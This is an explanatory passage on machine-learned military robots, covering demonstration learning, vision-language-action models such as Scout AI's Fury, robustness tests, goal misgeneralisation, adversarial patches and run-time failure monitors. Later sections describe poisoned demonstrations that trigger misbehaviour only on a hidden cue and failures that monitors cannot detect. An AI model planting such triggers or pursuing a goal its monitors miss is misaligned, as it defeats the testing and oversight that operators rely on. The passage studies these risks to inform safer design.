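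### Bad habits and diverging robots

Replay preserves whatever the teacher taught, including the mistakes. In a mild example from Xiao's results, a demonstration of the whole course produced a slower robot than only four short corrections did. The researchers suggest that the driver had been more cautious than the planner in places where the planner was already doing well, and that the robot learned that caution.

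A robot can pick up its teacher's habits, and a habit of driving slowly is easier to notice than one of always passing the well on the left. In Goecks's system, every command the person gives during an intervention becomes training data, with no separate check on whether the person was right to intervene. Using several teachers would reduce the influence of any one person's habits, but their styles may conflict. Teaching only where the robot fails gives it fewer chances to pick up bad habits. A written description of the task, like the one given to the simulated Warthog, can also help offset a careless demonstration.

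If each unit teaches its own robots, initially identical machines will gradually come to behave differently. They may diverge even if they are taught the same tasks. In Zhu's experiment without replay, the arm kept the last task it learned and lost most of the others, so two robots that learned the same five tasks in opposite orders would probably keep different skills. A soldier who changes units could then trust the new unit's robot to do something that only the old unit's robot could do. Similarly, a fault that mechanics find in one robot might not exist in the next.

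Sharing lessons between robots would reduce these differences, but the robots must interpret the data in the same way. A robot policy often outputs numbers on a standard scale, which software converts into physical movements. If two robots used different scales for this conversion, the same output could produce different movements. Zhu and colleagues found that recalculating the conversion scale for each task disrupted learning, while fixing it after the first task worked well.

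### Frozen models, depot updates and learning on the robot

An army can limit these problems by deciding where and when its robots may change.

| | Frozen model | Updates in batches from a depot | Learning on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy can change | Not after delivery | When the unit installs a new version | After any lesson |
| Who can check the change | Testers, before delivery | Testers, before each release | Mainly the soldier who gave the lesson |
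| Forgetting | None after delivery | Testers can catch it before release | May first appear in use |
| Robots of the same type | Stay the same | Stay the same if all get the update | Drift apart |
| Wait for a new behaviour | Until a replacement model arrives | Until the next release | Minutes to hours |

A frozen model is the easiest to test and the slowest to adapt, although a soldier could still tell the robot the name of an object.

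Depot updates let an army collect lessons from many units, discard the bad ones and test the result, but they may also lose some local detail. Xiao and colleagues tested a similar approach by teaching the Jackal on a series of courses, then using those lessons to guide another round of training in simulation. On the last course, the resulting policy took 81.6 seconds, compared with 103.4 for the original policy and 76.4 for the version a person had taught on that course.

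A fielded robot that learns onboard needs continual certification, which the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, described as a challenge in 2019. Lennon's river example is a compromise, because the robot learns during rehearsal and could keep its policy fixed during the mission. Safety would then depend largely on how well the robot estimates its own ability. The Jackal's confidence check is a simple version of this estimate, but a wrong answer there only wasted time.

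The designs used in the Army's experiments are easier to identify than those in service. Wigness and colleagues retrained their Husky on site, and Goecks's drone learned during simulated flights. In 2020 Lennon said that learning new behaviours after fielding "would be a significant step forward" for the Army, which implies that it was not yet normal practice. An outsider cannot tell which of the three designs Norinco's humanoid uses from press accounts or from watching it cross a training ground, because a robot built to any of them could make the same crossing. They would need its update records, or a chance to compare its behaviour before and after a lesson.

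## Large pretrained models that drive military vehicles and humanoids

Most of the Army's teaching experiments used a small network or left the steering to a conventional planner. Scout AI, a Californian company with an Army contract, starts with a much larger network. Its system, Fury, is a vision-language-action model, like those that civilian laboratories have trained on video of human hands. Before anyone drives a vehicle to teach it, such a model has already learned from pictures and text what many things look like and what they are called. Almost all the public evidence that this pretraining helps on military vehicles comes from the company and its suppliers, and there is even less evidence for military humanoids.

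### From captioned pictures to steering commands

Engineers start with a language model, which breaks text into short pieces called tokens and learns to predict the next one. They add an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process alongside words. Training the two together on pictures paired with text, such as captions, produces a vision-language model. Given a photograph of the village, it can answer "What is beside the well?", but it cannot move anything.

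Engineers train the model further on robot recordings so that it can control movement. Nominal's *Mission Brief* explains that each recording matches an instruction in words with video and telemetry (the robot's log of speed, steering and so on) from the same moments. Nominal, which supplies data software to Scout AI, credits Google DeepMind with pioneering the approach in 2023 for robots that handle objects.

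A training example now has three parts (o, ℓ, a), where o is the camera's view, ℓ is the instruction and a is the demonstrator's action. In the simplest version, training lowers the average of

−log π(a | o, ℓ),

which is the log loss of behavioural cloning with an instruction added. The network is far bigger than ALVINN's 29 hidden units, but this stage of training still rewards it for predicting what the demonstrator did.

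A language model outputs tokens, so engineers need a way to get steering commands from it. One way is to divide the range of each control into, say, 256 steps and give each step its own token. If the front wheels turn from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, each step is a little under a quarter of a degree. Other designs add a second, smaller network that converts the large model's internal numbers directly into smooth movements.

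Large networks are also slow, while a moving vehicle needs new commands many times a second. Many models therefore output a short batch of future actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the model processes another image. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 lasts half a second, in which a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres. If somebody steps into the road just after the camera takes a picture, the whole chunk is based on an image that does not show them.

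Chunks have a mixed effect on compounding errors. A one-minute run like the one on the Georgia dirt track has 3,000 steps, but with chunks of 25 steps the policy makes only 120 decisions, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. Within each chunk, though, the robot replays movements without checking them, much like the arm that learned a thousand tasks.

### What the pretraining adds

Suppose the village robot's demonstrations include instructions such as "stop behind the wall", but none of them shows an ambulance. A policy trained only on those drives has not learned to tell an ambulance from any other large obstacle. A pretrained model trained further on the same drives may still follow the order "stop behind the ambulance", because it learned what an ambulance looks like from captioned pictures and how to stop behind something from the drives. The operator can also use one model for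 many tasks by changing the instruction.

Captions contain little about how fast a loaded vehicle can take a bend in wet clay, so the model has to learn this from real or simulated driving. An order may also be ambiguous, since "behind the ambulance" could mean behind its rear doors or on the side hidden from the enemy. Unless the training included examples of stopping to ask, the model will output an action for one reading or the other.

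A model that recognises an object may still not behave competently around it. The model in *Open-HumanWAM*, for example, did much worse in simulation when the scenes varied at random. Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital* reported that James Gadea of Booz Allen Ventures, an investor in Scout AI, expects models of this kind to cope better with the "long tail of edge cases present on the battlefield", but he gave no figures to support this.

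### Fury and the Army contract

Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout AI in 2024 and announced Fury in April 2025. Soldiers would give orders by voice or text, and Fury would issue the motor commands. According to Defense One, a prototype ground vehicle and a prototype drone were already running on Fury at the company's proving ground in the Santa Cruz Mountains.

The company describes Fury's driving as fully learned and camera-only. Scout AI's web page *Multi-Domain Embodied AI* puts the minimum at a single camera, either ordinary or, for night missions, thermal. Cameras are attractive for military use because they only receive light or heat, while laser scanners and radars send out signals that an enemy can detect. Cameras are also much cheaper.

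A single camera does not measure distance directly. Without a laser scanner like the one on the Army's covert Husky, the network must estimate distance from the image and from how the image changes as the vehicle moves. Smoke, glare or mud on the lens could then keep the robot from seeing obstacles. Scout AI promises "human-like judgment in real time" in its announcement of its Army contract, *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (ASDNews, 2025), but the announcement contains no measurements of how often the vehicle misjudges a ditch or needs a person to take over.

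The Army described the same contract in more restrained terms. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army made agreements with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI worth about $15.5 million in total. Each company was to fit its software to the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, and give prototypes to soldiers for evaluation in May 2026. Colonel Ken Bernier, the project manager, called the effort a chance to "assess the reliability of commercial autonomy".

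Scout AI said in its announcement that purchases of up to $150 million could follow a 16-month performance period, which would end around December 2026. It also said that Edge Case Research will validate Fury's safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to field. An outside check of that argument is useful, but Scout AI chose the checker as a partner, and reviewing an argument doesn't measure how often the system fails on a test course. The soldiers' evaluation would be much better evidence, but the Army does not appear to have published its results.

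In April 2026, Scout AI (2026) announced $100 million in new funding and said it had booked $11 million in defence contracts in its first year and had 34 employees. In the same announcement, Otis claimed that the military had been promised "true, one-to-many autonomy for years" and that Fury "finally delivers it". The size of the investment shows that the backers found this credible, which is some evidence about the company but very little about how well the system drives.

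### Where the examples come from

Scout AI collects much of its data at Forge, a training centre near Paso Robles, California. Foxglove, which supplies Scout AI's robot-monitoring software, describes a daily cycle there. Former Army and special operations personnel run realistic missions five days a week. They give the robots instructions or demonstrations and mark points on a map, and the software stores all of this with the sensor data. Engineers retrain Fury at night, test it in the morning on real vehicles and in simulation, and review the results in the afternoon.

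The operators also talk into a microphone as they work. Nominal's examples include "Reverse into a K-turn" and a warning of "negative obstacles", meaning holes or ditches, to the left. After a run, operators add what they were thinking at the time. Other staff judge the robot's behaviour, and those judgements are also used to train it. This process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is related to the scoring that taught a program to play *Bowling*.

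The narration could help establish what a driver was trying to achieve, which silent demonstrations leave unclear. For example, a driver who says "keeping out of sight of that ridge" is clearly seeking concealment rather than shade, provided the remark is true. A driver who explains a choice hours later may give a neat reason for something done out of habit. Nominal and Foxglove both wrote about Scout AI as a satisfied customer, and neither reports how much the narration improves the driving.

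Nightly retraining updates a model in batches, with people reviewing the results before the next version. Scout AI also advertises "retraining on the edge" on its web page, which suggests learning on the robot or close to it. That would be in-field learning, which carries a risk that the model forgets old skills. The company does not explain on the page who would test a model retrained near the front.

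Simulation is a cheaper source of examples, and recent civilian work suggests that it can be a good one. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns a single video of a real scene into a simulated copy in which a robot can practise. It also describes "cousins", which are variations of the copy with different objects, scenes or tasks. Policies trained in simulation ran on real robots without further training. Adding object cousins improved their average success rate by 17%, scene cousins by 21% and task cousins by 40%.

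They also checked whether the simulator could predict which policies would do well in reality. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the average correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.911, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When the simulator ranked two policies in the wrong order, their real results were nearly the same. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test what a robot has learned before fielding it. However, all seven tasks involved handling objects, and a simulator that predicts those well may still be wrong about tyres in deep mud or an enemy who changes tactics.

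Combat footage comes from the right setting, but it is much better suited to training a target recogniser than to training a policy. CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* calls Ukraine a "battlefield laboratory" for unmanned warfare, and any drone or ground robot there with a working camera could supply recordings.

A target recogniser takes an image and outputs labels and positions, such as "armoured vehicle, upper left, 92% probable". To train one, people draw boxes around the objects in many images and name them, without needing to know how the drone was moving. Training a policy requires the video and the pilot's commands, recorded at the same moments. If nobody saved the commands, engineers need an inverse dynamics model to infer them from the video, and it must be trained on a drone that responds the same way.

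| Recording | Training a target recogniser | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated run on a test range | Possible once people label the objects, but the range may have few realistic targets | Direct, because the log includes the commands |
| Simulated run | Direct, because the simulator knows what each object is | Direct, if the simulated vehicle moves like the real one |
| Combat video alone | Possible once people label the objects | Only after someone infers the missing commands |
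| Combat video with the pilot's commands | Possible once people label the objects | Direct, but it copies the pilot's choices and mistakes |

The share of a recogniser's alarms that are false depends on where it is used, even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a recogniser might flag 90% of military vehicles and mistakenly flag 2% of civilian ones. On a front-line road with 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, it would flag 810 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so nearly every alarm would be right. On a town road with 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it would flag 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Footage gathered mainly at the front would give little warning of this.

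If crews mostly save and share recordings of flights that ended in a hit, those recordings will contain few examples of a pilot breaking off an attack because a civilian appeared. A policy cloned from them would have little to copy in that situation. Pomerleau found the same gap in recordings of smooth driving, but here the consequences would be much worse.

### A strike from a single order

Scout AI has shown one mission that ended in the use of force, in a video released in February (Scout AI, 2026). One ground vehicle and several drones carried out the mission in Central California. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes the drones destroying their target. Scout AI later called this a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission".

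By the company's account, a commander told the system the mission's goal, and Fury's orchestrator, the part of the system that coordinates vehicles, drew up a plan. Once the commander approved it, the orchestrator gave each machine its task and adjusted the plan as the situation changed. When one drone identified the target vehicle, the orchestrator redirected the others and "autonomously" arranged the actions that followed. The mission ended with an assessment of the damage.

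The commander therefore approved a plan. Scout AI does not mention a separate approval for the strike after the drone found the vehicle. It refers to a human operator "in the loop for supervision", which could mean someone who had to approve each attack or someone who could only watch and call it off. If the commander's order identified that particular vehicle, a person chose the target. If the order only described a vehicle, and nobody checked that the one the drone found matched the description, the drones and their software acted as an autonomous weapon system.

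The video also shows less about learned driving than it might seem to. The orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in a structured text format that the vehicle's existing software accepts, without changing the flight controllers or driving software. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that the orchestrator uses a vision-language-action model, but if it works as described, other software does the flying and steering. A mission could succeed because the orchestrator divided up the work well, even if every vehicle followed hand-written rules. Scout AI says that nobody scripted the mission or drove the vehicles by hand, but no independent observer appears to have tested that claim, and one successful video can't establish a failure rate.

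A DARPA test in October 2026 had a clearer division of labour. Four driverless vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, for simulated enemy forces. One climbed a hill while the others waited, and stopped when it spotted a possible target. Two more moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike followed on a target about 300 yards away (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*). An operator could review what the vehicles had found before deciding whether to send an explosive drone.

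Jason Gregory of DARPA said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that the movement and the detections were autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." DARPA's vehicles came from RACER, a five-year programme on off-road driving, and neither report describes them as running a vision-language-action model. Gregory also said they drive off-road at least as fast as a person could, but this is DARPA's own claim. Further tests, with serving soldiers, were due in December.

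### A university plan for teams of vehicles

The University of Michigan's Automotive Research Center has published a research plan with a similar aim to Scout AI's orchestrator, and more of the learning is public. The project, *Adaptive Vision-Language Model (VLM) and Vision-Language-Action Model (VLA) Enhanced Offroad Autonomy*, begins in 2026. The lead investigator, Yue Wang, and the students are at Clemson University. Jonathon Smereka of the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center is the government member of the team.

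The researchers want different kinds of vehicle to cooperate off-road despite limited sensors, radio links and computers. They propose multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several robots learn by trial and error at once. This is harder than teaching one robot, because each robot's situation changes as the others learn. They intend to begin with a large dataset of joint off-road tasks. They would then train a critic, a model that predicts how well a team's behaviour will turn out, so that the vehicles can learn from fewer attempts. Finally, they would build vision-language-action models that run on each vehicle and keep working if part of the team fails.

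The project page lists aims and questions but no results. According to the page, today's methods "often struggle to adapt policies across varied terrains". This is a more modest view of the field than the one in Scout AI's announcements, though the researchers are also optimistic about these models.

### The Army's humanoid competition

Humanoids are further behind. The U.S. Army ran a competition called xTechHumanoid to find out what they could do for a small unit in combat, such as guarding a checkpoint, clearing obstacles and fighting fires. Military Times reports that the Army received 103 submissions, chose 10 finalists, gave each $25,000, and picked five winners after a live event.

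One winner, IHMC Robotics, brought a humanoid called Alex. It followed voice commands to walk through a field, but a person with a remote control guided it through the woods and across gravel. Alex grasped a small shovel and started digging, but failed to pour the soil into a bucket. Then it collapsed, and people had to carry it away on a stretcher.

Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC, said the team's goal was to get the robot to the event, walking unsupported at a reasonable pace and responding to commands. By that standard, much of the demonstration worked. He also said that each of the Army's requirements, taken alone, was beyond the state of the art. For example, he said no existing robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and operate for 24 hours.

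The voice commands do not show that Alex used a vision-language-action model. A speech recogniser connected to a few fixed behaviours, such as "walk forward" and "stop", would produce the same walk through a field. The footage of the Norinco humanoid is similarly inconclusive.

The other four winners entered components or software rather than complete robots. Hydroplane and ACES Group entered power systems, though Hydroplane's fuel cell did not directly power a humanoid at the event. Ras Labs entered fingertip sensors sensitive enough for delicate objects. Sensors like these could measure grip force, which video does not capture. Velocity Explorations entered software that monitors radio traffic between people to work out what they are doing and decide how the robot should act. Together, the results look like a survey of useful parts, which is roughly how Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology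 officer, described the programme.

### Foundation's plans

Foundation Future Industries, an American start-up, has the boldest aims of the humanoid makers discussed here. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, told CBN that its robots would get into Humvees, pick up M4 rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns. He argues that because the military has built its vehicles, tools and weapons for the human body, a robot of the same shape could use all of them without modification. He also hopes that robots will take risks that soldiers would otherwise face.

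The company trains its robots on large amounts of data, including videos of people doing the tasks. If civilian experiments with such videos are a guide, it will also need recordings from robots, especially for gripping. LeBlanc names hands as one of the biggest hardware problems for humanoids. A humanoid would depend on its hands to pick up a rifle, change the magazine and clear a jam.

He said aircraft maintenance, especially on drones, is the use that has attracted the most excitement so far. Two humanoids could travel with a drone to a Pacific island, service it there and fly on with it to the next stop. CBN also presents this as a promise, and reports no trial of a Foundation robot repairing an aircraft, driving a Humvee or firing a weapon.

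In response to people who fear armed humanoids, LeBlanc notes that a landmine kills whoever touches it, friend or enemy, and argues that a weapon with artificial intelligence can only make better decisions than a pit with spikes in it. The comparison is fair in that a mine cannot distinguish between targets. But a mine stays where a soldier put it, while an armed humanoid can walk to another street and act on a mistaken decision there. Griffin, whose robot had just been through the Army's trial, opposed letting humanoids make life-or-death decisions, pointing out that people can easily confuse or manipulate current AI models.

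## Failures outside the training examples, and keeping a person in control

A learned policy can succeed almost every time in familiar conditions but fail when something changes. A mechanic may accidentally refit a camera at a slightly different angle, or an enemy may change something on purpose. Some changes reveal that a robot learned a different goal that happened to match the intended one during training. The best measurements of these failures come from civilian robot arms and video games, so they are indirect evidence about military vehicles.

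### Changed conditions

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. The strongest models complete more than 95% of the tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the tasks while changing one kind of condition at a time: the camera position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the arrangement of the objects.

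Each of the ten models did worst either when the camera moved or when the arm started in a new position. Three papers from 2026 report the same test on newer models. *RoboSeed* covers ABot-M0, *ΔWAM* covers the model of the same name, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* covers w²VLA. The table gives success rates for these three models and for two of the models that Fei and colleagues tested.

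| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | π0 (2025 test) | ABot-M0 (2026) | ΔWAM (2026) | w²VLA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 88.6% |
| Camera moved | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% | 9.8% |
| New starting position | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 96.2% | – |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% | 91.2% | 88.6% |
| Lighting altered | 85.8% | 79.6% | 94.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
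| Objects rearranged | 77.1% | 70.4% | – | 58.4% | 67.3% |

The models were trained differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The newer ones perform better under some changes, and a new starting position hardly affects ΔWAM. But every model in the table fails more than a third of the time when the camera moves. A military workshop would cause this kind of change whenever it transferred a policy to a taller vehicle or replaced a damaged camera mount.

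A second camera can help when one fails. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black one, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the camera overlooking the scene, three models with another camera on the arm's wrist still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts.

Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, because the models made little use of them. The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. When they told models to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The models had learned which task usually went with each scene. If a soldier redirected such a robot in the middle of a mission, it might carry on with the old order.

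Physical robots also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that leading models have a success rate of 80 to 90% on tasks from their training, and 30 to 60% on real robots given new instructions.

### A capable robot with the wrong goal

A robot that stalls in unfamiliar surroundings is easy to notice. Goal misgeneralisation can be harder to notice, because the robot keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this failure experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

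Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The training program gave the policy 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the policy became good at reaching it. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The policy still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

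In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin. This ambiguity resembles the one between shade and concealment in the village, but there the robot had to guess the soldier's goal from demonstrations. In CoinRun, the engineers wrote the correct reward function, and training still produced a policy that went right instead of going to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that this failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work elsewhere, and some other goal must be correlated with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common. In another game, they trained a policy to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

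In a third game, the policy earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the policy routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which a policy trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. In both cases, though, the researchers knew to vary the coin's position. The engineers of a supply robot might not notice that every depot in its training runs was at the end of a road. If the unit later moved the depot halfway along the road, the robot could still drive well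 but go past the depot towards the enemy.

*CoinRun* (2023), subtitled "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", describes a different approach, in which the policy kept learning in the new levels without any reward information there. A military robot using this approach would be learning in the field, which creates testing problems.

All these experiments took place in simple games. The closest result from robot arms is Fei's finding that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object had moved. The researchers concluded that the models had partly memorised the object's usual position. But a robot could also miss a grasp in a new position because it lacks skill, and a success rate does not distinguish between these causes.

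### Deliberate interference

Researchers have shown that a printed pattern in a camera's view can make a vision-language-action model fail. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that such a pattern cut a physical arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that the average success rate across four types of task fell from 98.25% to 5.75% in simulation.

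The simulated attack targeted the same model it was designed on. An enemy without a copy of the model would probably do less well, but could get one from a captured robot. The success rates show only that the arm failed at its task, not that an attacker could make it do a particular job instead, which would be a more serious problem for an armed machine.

An enemy can use older forms of deception without knowing how the robot's model works. A robot that has learned to stay close to walls may treat a canvas screen as cover, and a target recogniser trained on pictures of vehicles may flag a wooden decoy. Human soldiers fall for decoys too, but they can become suspicious when something looks too easy. A learned policy lacks this safeguard unless training has provided an equivalent.

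An enemy could also interfere before the robot is deployed, by getting bad examples into the training data. Some bad examples would teach the robot to do its job badly, which ordinary testing has a fair chance of exposing. Others would teach it to misbehave only when it sees a particular cue, so it could pass every test that doesn't include the cue.

Even accidental bad examples do harm. In the simulated navigation study by Wang and colleagues, the robot collided more often after training on crashes that nobody had marked as crashes. The CoinRun result shows that a small share of unusual examples can change which goal a policy learns. That change was an improvement, but a small share of hostile examples might change the goal for the worse.

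The risk that someone will plant hostile demonstrations grows with the number of people who can contribute data. A robot that learns from many units, contractors and public video collections gives an attacker far more points of entry than one that learns from a single team's recordings. Replaying old demonstrations to keep the robot from forgetting them would also preserve the hostile ones. An army can record who supplied each demonstration and keep earlier versions of the robot's learned policy, so that it can remove a suspect batch and retrain.

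### How a monitor notices trouble

A run-time monitor checks a learned policy during operation and can issue a warning, stop the policy or override it. It only has to detect signs that the policy may be failing, and it can do this without working out the correct action.

One such sign is disagreement. Engineers train several policies on the same demonstrations, starting each from different random parameters. If there are K policies and their average output is π̄(o), their disagreement in situation o is the variance

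D(o) = (1/K) Σ [πₖ(o) − π̄(o)]².

On a familiar stretch of road, five policies might choose steering angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, a variance of 0.4. In front of a collapsed house, which was not in their training data, they might choose −20, −5, 3, 12 and 25 degrees, a variance of about 232. The demonstrations led the policies to agree on the road, but nothing in training determined how they should steer near the rubble.

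Policies trained on the same data can also agree on the same mistake. Five robots that had all learned to seek shade would all go down the market street, in front of the lookout. Policies may also disagree when nothing is wrong, such as when there are two good ways around a boulder. Running five large models at once also takes a lot of computing power. Sampling several actions from a single model takes less, but *SAFE* found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 take about one and a half times as long, and a related model more than twice as long.

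*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) detects failures using two signs that need only one model. Its monitor compares the numbers inside the network with those that the training data produced, and gives unusual combinations a high score. It also compares successive action chunks. Suppose the model plans 25 actions, carries out 10 and then plans again. The last 15 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 15 of the new one. If successive plans keep contradicting each other, the policy is probably failing. The monitor raises an alarm when either score passes its threshold, and it adds only 1 to 2% to the model's running time.

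The monitor in *SAFE* instead learns from past failures. The researchers found that when a model was failing, its internal numbers tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn those numbers into a failure score. The monitor can recognise failures in tasks it has not seen before, but somebody has to collect the failed runs first.

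### Setting the alarm threshold

The monitor raises an alarm only when a score passes a threshold. It keeps interrupting good runs if the threshold is too low and misses failures if the threshold is too high.

Engineers can set it with successful runs that they kept out of the monitor's training. In the simplest version, they note the highest score in each run and put these scores in order. For a false-alarm rate of at most α with n runs, the threshold is the score in position

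k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95. The score of a new good run is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places before, between and after the 99 old scores, and 5 of those places are above the threshold. So at most about 5% of good runs should set off the alarm. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. *SAFE* and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use versions that let the threshold change during a run, because a score that is normal at the end of a task may be alarming at the start.

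The formula also determines how many runs the method needs. Seligmann and colleagues had only 20 for each task. At α = 0.05, k is 20, so the highest score sets the threshold, and one unusual run can make the monitor much less sensitive. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 successful runs.

The monitor's guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, but a monitor is most useful when they differ. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFECAST* that thresholds become unreliable when clutter, lighting or wording differ from those in the calibration runs. They address this by including runs with such changes when training the monitor and setting its threshold.

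On a physical arm running π0, the method raised the monitor's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. But a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs were failures. With a related model, the improved monitor scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 that constant alarms would have scored. The method helps, but on these figures it does not make the monitor dependable in unfamiliar conditions.

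### How well monitors perform

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports one of the best results in simulation, and *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a good one from a physical robot that packed reels. After an alarm, that robot could start a prepared recovery routine. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when a simulated arm has made no progress for some time.

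| Monitor | Setting | Failures caught | False alarms in good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | Simulation | 99% | 3% |
| The same | Physical robot | – | 13% |
| *RoboMonitor* | Physical robot, packing reels | 15 of 18 | None observed |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Physical robot, one task with blocks | 52% | None observed |
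| No-progress monitor (Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues) | Simulation | 87.9% | 7.25% |

The results from physical robots come from few trials. The 13% comes from tests with only eight successful runs per task, so a single false alarm makes a large difference. If each failure in the reel-packing test happened in a separate trial, 22 of the 40 trials had no failures. A monitor that wrongly interrupted one good run in ten would still have about a 10% chance of raising no false alarms in those 22 trials.

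Engineers can combine monitors to catch more failures. For example, Sentinel combines a check on action chunks with a vision-language model that tracks the robot's progress. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), it detected more than 97% of unknown failures across simulated and physical robots. But when either check can raise the alarm, the combined system produces false alarms from both.

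Some failures produce no signal that these monitors can detect. Seligmann and colleagues warn that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its internal numbers look normal and its plans agree with each other. A robot competently pursuing the wrong goal could go undetected in the same way. They say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody should rely on it alone around people.

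### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would on average catch 95 failures, miss 5, and raise 4,995 false alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failed runs | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 good runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Of the monitor's 5,090 alarms, only 95 are real, or about 1 in 54, even though both of its rates seem good.

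As with the target recogniser on the town road, this happens because real cases are rare. Laboratory tests hide the effect because the robots in them fail often. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal's main test, the policy failed in about 14% of runs, so about two-thirds of the no-progress monitor's alarms were real. If engineers then improved the policy and left the monitor alone, a smaller share of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real for the robot that fails once in 1,000 runs, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

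Such a monitor may still be worth having. It raises about 53 false alarms for each real one, so acting on every alarm makes sense if the benefit of catching one failure outweighs the harm of 53 needless interruptions. It clearly does if an interruption takes a minute and a failure would send the vehicle into a ravine, but it may not if each interruption leaves the robot standing in view of the enemy.

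Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the savings from detecting a failure early with the losses from a false alarm for their simulated arm. They assumed that after any alarm the run would be stopped, the scene reset and the task restarted. A failed run lasted 220 steps, and the no-progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average, so each detected failure saved 87 steps. They counted the time of a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset, which made those 87 steps equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the arm had to restart a task it would have finished.

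At those prices, acting on the alarms would lower the total cost only if the monitor interrupted fewer than 1.01% of good runs. It interrupted 7.25%, so using it cost more than never intervening. A plain timer that stopped every run at step 168 did better than the monitor but still saved nothing. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A more elaborate monitor, modelled on the one in *SAFE*, had the same target but reached 26.5%.

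These results come from simulated arms that failed only by running out of time, without damage or injury, so an early alarm could save only a little time. A military robot's failures would often be worse, which makes more false alarms tolerable. A unit would have to redo the calculation using the consequences it would face, including those of stopping the robot.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

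When an alarm goes off, the robot may have to respond before any person can. One design pairs the learned policy with a much simpler controller that engineers can check thoroughly, such as one that brakes in a straight line. The engineers work out which states are safe, meaning that the simple controller can always stop the vehicle from there without hitting anything. Before carrying out each command from the learned policy, the robot calculates whether it would still be in a safe state afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over.

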